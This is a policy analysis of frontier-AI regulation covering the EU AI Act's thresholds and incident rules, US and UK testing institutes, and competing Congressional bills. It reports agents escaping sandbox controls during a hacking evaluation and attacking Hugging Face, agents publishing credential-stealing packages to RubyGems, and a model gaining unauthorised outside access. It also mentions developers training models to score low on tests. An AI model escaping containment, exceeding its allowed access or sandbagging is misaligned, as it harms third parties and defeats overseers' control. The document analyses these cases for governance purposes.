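The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a large effect on the EU because of the models' reach or the harm they could spread. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as AI improves, but it is hard to test whether a model meets it, so the Act also presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

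A developer whose model passes that figure must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, based on criteria that include its benchmark results, number of users, autonomy and the tools it can use.

| Instrument | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, adopted by the Commission unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (extendable to six) | The 10<sup>25</sup> figure, the benchmarks used alongside it, the criteria for designating a model | The developer's basic duties, or the law's focus on models |
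| Code of practice | How companies that sign it assess risks, test models and report incidents | Who the law covers |
| Commission guidelines | How the Commission itself interprets terms such as "provider" | How a court interprets them |
| New legislation | Anything, including definitions, exemptions and maximum fines | |

The Act's test is better designed than the American supercomputer controls were, because the legal standard is capability and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds and "supplement" its indicators, but dropping compute altogether would probably take new legislation.

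The code of practice has been the quickest of these instruments to produce. Independent experts drafted it in less than a year, with comments from companies and others, and finished in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. It names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Formal standards for general-purpose models are much further off. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested them by October 2026.

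### A worked example

Suppose company A publishes a model that it trained with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Company B downloads it and uses another 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to teach it to reason through software problems. Company B then lets the model work on each problem for hours, trying a hundred approaches and keeping the best. The resulting system is as good at finding security flaws as models trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

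The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning before release as training, so the total is 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, which is below the threshold. The hours of reasoning don't count toward this total because they come after training, so nobody has to notify the Commission on the basis of compute.

It is also unclear who would have to. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider, with the legal duties that follow, only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. B used 30%. Had it used 35%, or 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, it would have become a provider. Had it used those 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to modify a model trained with twice as much compute, it would not have. Yet the extra danger comes from B's changes, and A may not know about them.

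GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is above the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Much smaller models have since outperformed it, so the proxy would cover GPT-4 but miss a stronger model.

The Commission could deal with B under the present law, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission can designate a model whatever its compute. But it would first have to find out what B's model could do. The leading developers' newest models are almost certainly far above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, so for now the problem mostly concerns smaller models that other companies have improved.

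### Agents

Agents expose the mismatch between models and systems that Caputo pointed out. In an FAQ online in April 2026, the European Commission called its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". It was still seeking contractors to help evaluate the safety of agents.

The Act reaches agents indirectly. A developer of a model with systemic risk has to consider loss of control, and under the code it should also test what the model can do with suitable tools. But a separate company that builds an agent on that model usually has no duties under the chapter. It falls under the high-risk rules only if it intends the agent for one of the listed uses, such as screening job applicants, a condition that rests on the 2021 assumption about intended purpose.

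### The breach of July 2026

The Act's hardest test so far came in July 2026, when agents escaped during OpenAI's internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and about 700 of roughly 1,200 attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July. OpenAI also informed the AI Office.

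Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI's report, though the report looks like a success for the Act. The first difficulty is the definition of a "serious incident". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) points out that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack on Hugging Face, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

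The Commission had already tried to close this gap. Its guidelines and the code both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code normally gives companies five days to report one. Bastians and Herbosch think a court should accept this reading because the reporting duty is meant to keep the regulator informed. Their argument is reasonable, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

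The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the Act treats a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to clarify its position.

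Bastians and Herbosch reach the opposite conclusion. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The duty applies even if a model contributes only indirectly to an incident, and a useful report would then have to describe the internal model too. The argument is sound, but it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having been released before the attack. If only internal models had been involved, the duty might not have applied, because the preamble says that the rules should not cover a model used purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights.

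OpenAI's report is also weak evidence that the reporting duty works, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public. In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public repository of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI filed no formal report, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

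### Powers from 2 August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, within weeks of the breach. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can now demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The office's director, Lucilla Sioli, said in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* that fines could reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict a model's availability in the EU.

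The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026). An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026).

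Before August, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to grant access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the powers due in August would secure access if the Commission needed it. The contrast between voluntary access and access the Commission can compel is the best evidence that the legal powers matter.

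Staffing may limit how the AI Office can use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), about one for each company the office wrote to that month. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It has more technical help than AIG's supervisor had in 2008, but each leading developer has far more staff who understand its models.

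### The digital omnibus

Lawmakers postponed the older part of the Act while the AI Office was preparing to enforce the chapter on models. The Commission proposed the delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied.

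| Provision | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with two prohibitions added from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
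| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One of the new prohibitions covers "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The omnibus also expanded the AI Office's supervisory role, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission had proposed putting the office in charge of systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. That would let one regulator examine both a company's model and the agent it sells, which would reduce but not eliminate the problem of separate categories.

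The official reasons for the delay were missing standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Critics attacked the delay from both sides. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that it would hurt consumers, because a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the high-risk rules as excessive and the changes as "more cosmetic than real", since they mainly gave Brussels more time.

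The omnibus took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original law, so the EU can amend the Act quickly when a deadline is close. But most of the important changes were to dates. Lawmakers finished the omnibus before the Hugging Face breach became public, and they did not change the definition of a serious incident.

The dates also complicate the case for starting early. The rules based on intended use came first but were not ready, because they depended on the overdue technical standards. Negotiators added the chapter on models late, kept its duties general, and left the details to a code that experts could write quickly. Those duties took effect on time.

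### Outdated on arrival, or ready when needed

There is a strong case that the Act's definitions were outdated on arrival. The 2021 proposal did not address general-purpose models, and the chapter later added to cover them fits poorly with agents, modified models and accidents before release. In each case the Commission has had to rely on guidelines or a voluntary code. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, rejects the criticism. She told Reuters, in a story carried by Dunya News, that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. This is a fair defence of the Act's duties, which have aged better than the definitions that determine when they apply.

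Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should target uses and impacts rather than models, because technical properties such as compute are often poor proxies for harm. That advice makes sense for hiring or credit, where the harm depends on the use. It would not have helped in the July 2026 breach, where the main attacker was an internal model with no customers and the agents were supposed to stay inside a test. A law that classified only intended uses, as the Commission first proposed, would probably have given the AI Office no authority over the breach.

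The opposite reading is that the EU was better prepared than other major regimes to act when powers were needed. The FTC also opened an investigation, using a law from 1914, but it has to show unfairness or deception. The AI Office can ask a developer directly how it tests and contains its models, and can then examine the models itself.

It is harder to say how much of this the EU owes to its early start. Its enforcement powers took effect a little over five years after the Commission's proposal. If the EU had started only after ChatGPT's release and taken equally long, those powers would have taken effect in early 2028. But less than four years passed between the Council's position of December 2022 and the start of enforcement, so a separate law on general-purpose models begun at that point might also have been ready by August 2026. The early start therefore saved between nothing and about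 a year and a half. It probably saved some time, because the Commission usually spends a year or more preparing a new proposal, and in 2022 negotiators already had a bill to amend.

By early December 2026, the AI Office had not announced a decision on either company. If it claims authority over escaped test models, a developer could challenge that in the EU's courts. If it decides that the research exemption applies, only the Parliament and the Council can amend the Act to cover such models. That would probably take longer than the omnibus did, because developers have more reason to oppose oversight of their internal research than they had to oppose a postponed deadline.

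## AI rules and testing bodies in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain have relied mainly on executive orders, state laws and testing bodies that officials set up without legislation, whereas the EU put most of its AI rules into one statute. The American and British arrangements have changed several times since 2023, sometimes for reasons other than changes in AI.

### Thresholds in operations and dollars

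President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a small specialised model might still help somebody design a pathogen. The main state laws since then have kept only the higher threshold.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold would only have risen with inflation. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, warning that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

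At 2024 prices, the two conditions covered mostly the same models. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price of computing halves, the same training costs about $69 million, and the law no longer covers the model even though it is just as capable.

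A bigger problem was that better training methods let developers build capable models well below SB 1047's thresholds. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for $5.576 million, less than 6% of the bill's cost threshold. By a standard approximation, the training took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the computing threshold. V3 matched leading American models on many benchmarks, and a month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best.

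DeepSeek got its figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also omits salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that produced R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had invested more than $500 million in chips. Competing with OpenAI therefore cost far more than $6 million. But SB 1047 would also have left out most of these costs, because it counted only the computing used in training, so DeepSeek's higher total spending does not justify the bill's $100 million threshold.

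The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) observed that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but dropped the training-cost test. It puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, kept the $100 million test. It also covered models that cost more than $5 million in computing to make by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Amendments later brought the act closer to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws now use revenue to identify large developers. Illinois has since passed a law on the same subjects, according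 to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Who could change the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models | The Secretary of Commerce |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | A state agency for operations, the legislature for dollars |
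| SB 53, 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| S. 2938, 2025 (proposed) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Congress, if the Secretary of Energy proposes a change |

The last row describes a Senate bill whose threshold would have been especially hard to correct. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that Congress would have had to pass a joint resolution to adopt a new definition, and a joint resolution faces nearly all the obstacles of an ordinary law.

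A company's revenue is harder to reduce than its training costs, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. It mainly identifies companies that can afford the paperwork. A company with no product could train a very capable model and have no revenue.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. These are costs of using models, so they do not show how fast training costs fall. But the same money buys a user about thirteen times as many attempts at a problem a year later, and these thresholds, like the EU's, do not count those attempts.

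There is still a good argument for the 10<sup>26</sup> figure. The first model to acquire a dangerous ability will probably come from one of the largest training runs, so a regulator should be able to use a compute threshold to decide whom to watch first. But like the EU's threshold, it misses smaller models that later gain the same abilities, and a legislature that wanted to cover them would have to lower the number.

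### Tests that stopped working

Regulators could test what models can do instead of using compute thresholds, but tests may go out of date even sooner. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software and runs hidden tests on its solutions. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after programmers had screened out problems that seemed unfair. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the hidden tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

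METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a test whose hardest tasks took eight times as long as the best model could manage would reach its limit in about eleven months. A test meant to last three years would need tasks about a thousand times as long as the best model could manage at the start. With METR's figure of 27 hours as the starting point, such a task would take one person nearly fourteen years of full-time work. METR's method depends on timing skilled people, which would be impossible for tasks of that length even if somebody could write them.

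Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2024 that required a licence for any model scoring above 85% on SWE-bench Verified, as a proxy for the ability to write attack software. If the hidden tests wrongly reject a fifth of correct solutions, even a model that solved every problem correctly would score 80% and not need a licence. A 50% threshold would soon have covered small models that pose little danger. Developers could also raise a model's score without making it a better programmer by training it on the published problems, or avoid the licence by training it to do badly.

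The agency's staff would probably notice this within months. But the Supreme Court held in its 2014 greenhouse gas case that an agency cannot rewrite a number in a statute, and it would be unlikely to treat the name of a test differently. Staff could run better tests unofficially, but the results would not decide who needed a licence, so the agency would keep certifying that dangerous models were below the limit.

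### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI has suggested a measure that does not depend on a fixed set of tasks. A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is. Perplexity measures how surprised it is by the words that actually follow:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each correct word (in practice, often a fragment of a word). A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to 50%, its perplexity falls to 2, and lower is better. Fresh text is easy to find, so a regulator would not need to invent harder problems each year.

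OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. It reports how well OpenAI's models, before the later training that turns them into products, predicted company code they had not seen. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

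Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

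This last objection is the most serious for a regulator. A lab could stop improving its model's predictions and still make the model more dangerous through practice, without reaching the limit. A company could also game the limit easily, because it benefits when its model looks worse. For example, it could leave most computer code out of the first stage of training and teach it afterwards.

Perplexity may still be useful as a warning sign. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that the measure underlying perplexity had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Officials would want to know that, but it also shows how hard it would be to set the limit in advance, because a limit that looked seven years away at the old pace would have been reached in one. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors,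 and each may prefer a measure that suits its own methods. Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement among labs, who could drop a bad measure much faster than Congress could. American supercomputer controls in the 1990s kept a discredited unit of speed for years, partly because a statute had adopted it.

### Two institutes without a statute

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Neither legislature had passed a law to create one, so each government could later change its institute's purpose by announcement.

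The British institute grew out of a government taskforce and belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Much of its technical work stayed the same. It had already tested whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million research programme on keeping AI systems under control.

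The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted that week. Its new duties included testing models for national security risks, assessing foreign AI, and resisting foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American companies.

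The government's priorities changed again in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (longform.social, *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release*, 2026). By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described approval before release as the administration's current approach. A White House task force had also given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

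These changes took weeks or months, while a statute would probably have taken years. If Congress had written the 2023 institute's purposes into law, CAISI might have found it harder to take on new work after Mythos. But the lack of a statute also let the government tell CAISI to oppose regulation abroad, and a later government could shut it down as easily. Its testing agreements are voluntary, so a company could withdraw when it had a model it did not want anyone to examine.

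Some members of Congress have tried to make CAISI permanent. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, borrowed text from an older bipartisan bill that would establish CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it. Legal status would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not guarantee its funding, because Congress decides each year how much of an authorised sum to provide. A director appointed by the Secretary would also probably follow the Secretary's priorities.

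### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft. On 23 July they introduced its central part as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that moving from draft to bill took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations but adds two higher tiers. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Development spending includes most of what DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure left out. But a developer must meet both conditions, so a well-funded company with almost no revenue could spend billions and stay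 out of the upper tiers.

The July bill would let the new regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce, raise these thresholds but not lower them. It tells the Under Secretary to aim for a level that covers models posing catastrophic risk, and to take account of more efficient algorithms. Such algorithms usually reduce the computing needed to build a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a developer built a dangerous model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover it. The ban on lowering thresholds protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, and it may have helped to win Republican support. Officials could reduce the law's coverage by rule but would need Congress to extend it, whereas regulation usually expands more easily than it shrinks.

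The bill is much more flexible about tests. The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, which are private assessors that the Under Secretary licenses. Applicants would have to explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if technological change made those methods obsolete. These provisions don't name any benchmarks, so changing benchmarks would not require an amendment. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, argued for this approach in a statement published by Capitol Releases, saying that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work."

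Private assessors still need a capable regulator, because someone in government has to recognise when the assessors' methods are obsolete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a similar framework, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading labs. It adds that compulsory testing by CAISI would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow.

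The bill also sets a fixed list of dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts without human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The bill expressly counts intangible property as property, which avoids one of the doubts about the EU's definition of a serious incident.

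Supporters of the FRONTIER Act soon wanted to change it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was seeking new wording after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In November, four months after the July draft, Trahan released a revised version that added recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds a more capable successor, to the list of catastrophic risks. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) links that concern to reports from Anthropic and OpenAI about how much AI was speeding up their research. Trahan could correct the list by publishing a new draft, but correcting an enacted list would have taken another act of Congress.

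The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The Secretary could renew the longer order only with fresh evidence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no other federal body could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent agencies from issuing conflicting orders, but if the bill's definition of such risk missed a new danger, another agency would find it harder to act.

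### Three bills in December 2026

Two proposals now compete with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the proposals and describe a common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER row below combines the July text with the changes reported in November.

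| Bill | Fixed in the statute | What the regulator may update | What expires or starts late |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | A list of catastrophic risks and use of private assessors, with no binding federal safety standards | Thresholds (upwards only), rules for developers' safety plans, assessors' licences | Emergency orders end after 45 or 90 days |
| MONITOR | Approval before release and use of private assessors | The evaluations | No end date reported |
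| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, required human oversight | Most measures start after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act would give the regulator the most discretion. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the computing and other inputs they use. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would need a measure of capability to enforce a limit on growth, and the dispute over perplexity suggests it would have to change that measure more than once.

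The SAFE AI Act delegates so much that it depends heavily on who runs CAISI, whose name and remit changed within five months of President Trump's return to office. An administration that disliked the law could set weak standards without repealing it. It would have less control over the liability rules, which courts would apply, and over stronger state laws, which the bill would leave in place. Both would therefore offer some protection if CAISI's leaders lost interest.

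Under MONITOR, if every advanced model needs approval, an understaffed regulator has to delay releases or approve models it has not properly examined. FRONTIER requires less of the government, but an assessor's warning would carry less weight without binding standards to compare a model with.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for eighteen months. At the pace METR reported, AI time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. CAISI needs some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, so an earlier date might only lead to missed deadlines like those in the EU.

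### The three-year limit on displacing state law

The June draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. One target was a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The idea resembled an earlier proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, whose draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), included a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

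If a ban on state laws expired after three years, deadlock in Congress would favour the states, because the ban would lapse unless a large coalition renewed it. A permanent ban would last until a similar coalition repealed it. But the states could not respond to new dangers during the three years, and companies would not know which rules they would face in the fourth. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

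July's bill would have overridden less state law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that it would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left the use of AI to the states. The November version made federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, and neither MONITOR nor SAFE AI would override stronger state laws. In less than six months, the main proposals went from restricting the states to relying on them to fill gaps.

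None of the three bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. California may act sooner. On 18 November it released a report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, that recommended letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January, a year after SB 53 took effect.

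## Ways to keep a mandate flexible, and what they cost

Each of the three AI bills before Congress would let a regulator update thresholds, evaluations or safety standards. Legislators can also keep a mandate flexible in other ways. Some make its assumptions about danger easier to change, while others do the same for its jurisdiction or methods, and all have drawbacks.

### Definitions that an agency can change

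A statute can regulate "frontier models" and leave an agency to define the term. Winter and Bullock favour this kind of delegation, which makes the agency's jurisdiction more flexible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise calls for thresholds that officials can readily update.

American controls on chip exports show how this can work. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then altered two of its chips to stay within the limits and sold them in China. In October 2023 the department extended the rule to cover the altered chips and waived the usual 30-day wait, according to *The governance misspecification problem*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she would control any such redesign "the very next day". This correction had taken a year, which is still much faster than most statutes are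 amended.

A domestic AI regulator would probably be slower than export-control regulators, because export rules can skip public comment and a rule on releasing a chatbot at home usually could not. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that ordinary rulemaking will not keep up with improvements in algorithms, and that an agency's licensing criteria must not be arbitrary. The agency would therefore have to move quickly and still justify each new numerical threshold.

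Legislators also give up this flexibility to win support. Early versions of California's SB 1047 had no cost threshold and used a definition that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think the $100 million threshold was probably added to assure start-ups that the bill would affect only very large businesses. Small companies benefit from having the threshold in the statute because officials cannot change it.

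### Purpose clauses

In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that officials in the early days of steam trains feared passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. A speed limit would have locked in the wrong assumption, whereas a law with the stated purpose of keeping passengers alive would have given inspectors a reason to look at boilers.

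A purpose clause can also require courts to interpret every other provision in light of the law's aim. Even judges who stick closely to a law's wording then have to consider its purpose, because the wording requires it. With such a clause, an agency would have a better argument that a duty on "models" also covers an AI agent built from one. But the clause helps only where the wording leaves some doubt, so it could not lower a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to 10<sup>25</sup>.

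*The governance misspecification problem* concedes that there is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work, though judges have relied on them in several important cases. The 2019 act that ordered the NRC to write Part 53 has a clause about accommodating advanced reactors, but it also set a deadline, so the clause may have had little to do with the result.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

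In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Skladany proposes that legislators now pass rules that take effect only if a stated event occurs. A law might raise unemployment benefits if AI destroyed jobs and improve sick leave if it created them. It could also ban training data about herd behaviour and other human weaknesses once models reached a set benchmark. Companies would know beforehand which rules each advance in AI would trigger, and few rules would bind anyone at first.

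OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have voluntarily pledged to add particular safeguards if their models gain particular dangerous abilities. Skladany considers the pledges insufficient because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties, and leave private companies to decide what is safe enough.

With a trigger, legislators do not have to guess when a danger will arrive, but they still have to guess what it will be, what will signal it and which response will work. A benchmark may stop working within eighteen months, as SWE-bench Verified did, and a trigger based on actual deaths would come too late. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that a draft bill from Anthropic would apply only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, so somebody would still have to predict whether a model could do that much harm. A safer design would let the regulator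 decide, on any good evidence, that the trigger condition has been met, and require it to publish its reasons.

### Duties without prescribed means

A legislature can require companies to control a risk but let them choose how, so they can improve their safeguards without waiting for a new rule. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely partly on developers' own safety frameworks, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

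China's standard for generative AI is far more prescriptive. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, report that the standard requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking what a model generates. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A company can easily tell whether it complies, but its model could pass and still be dangerous in ways the questions don't cover.

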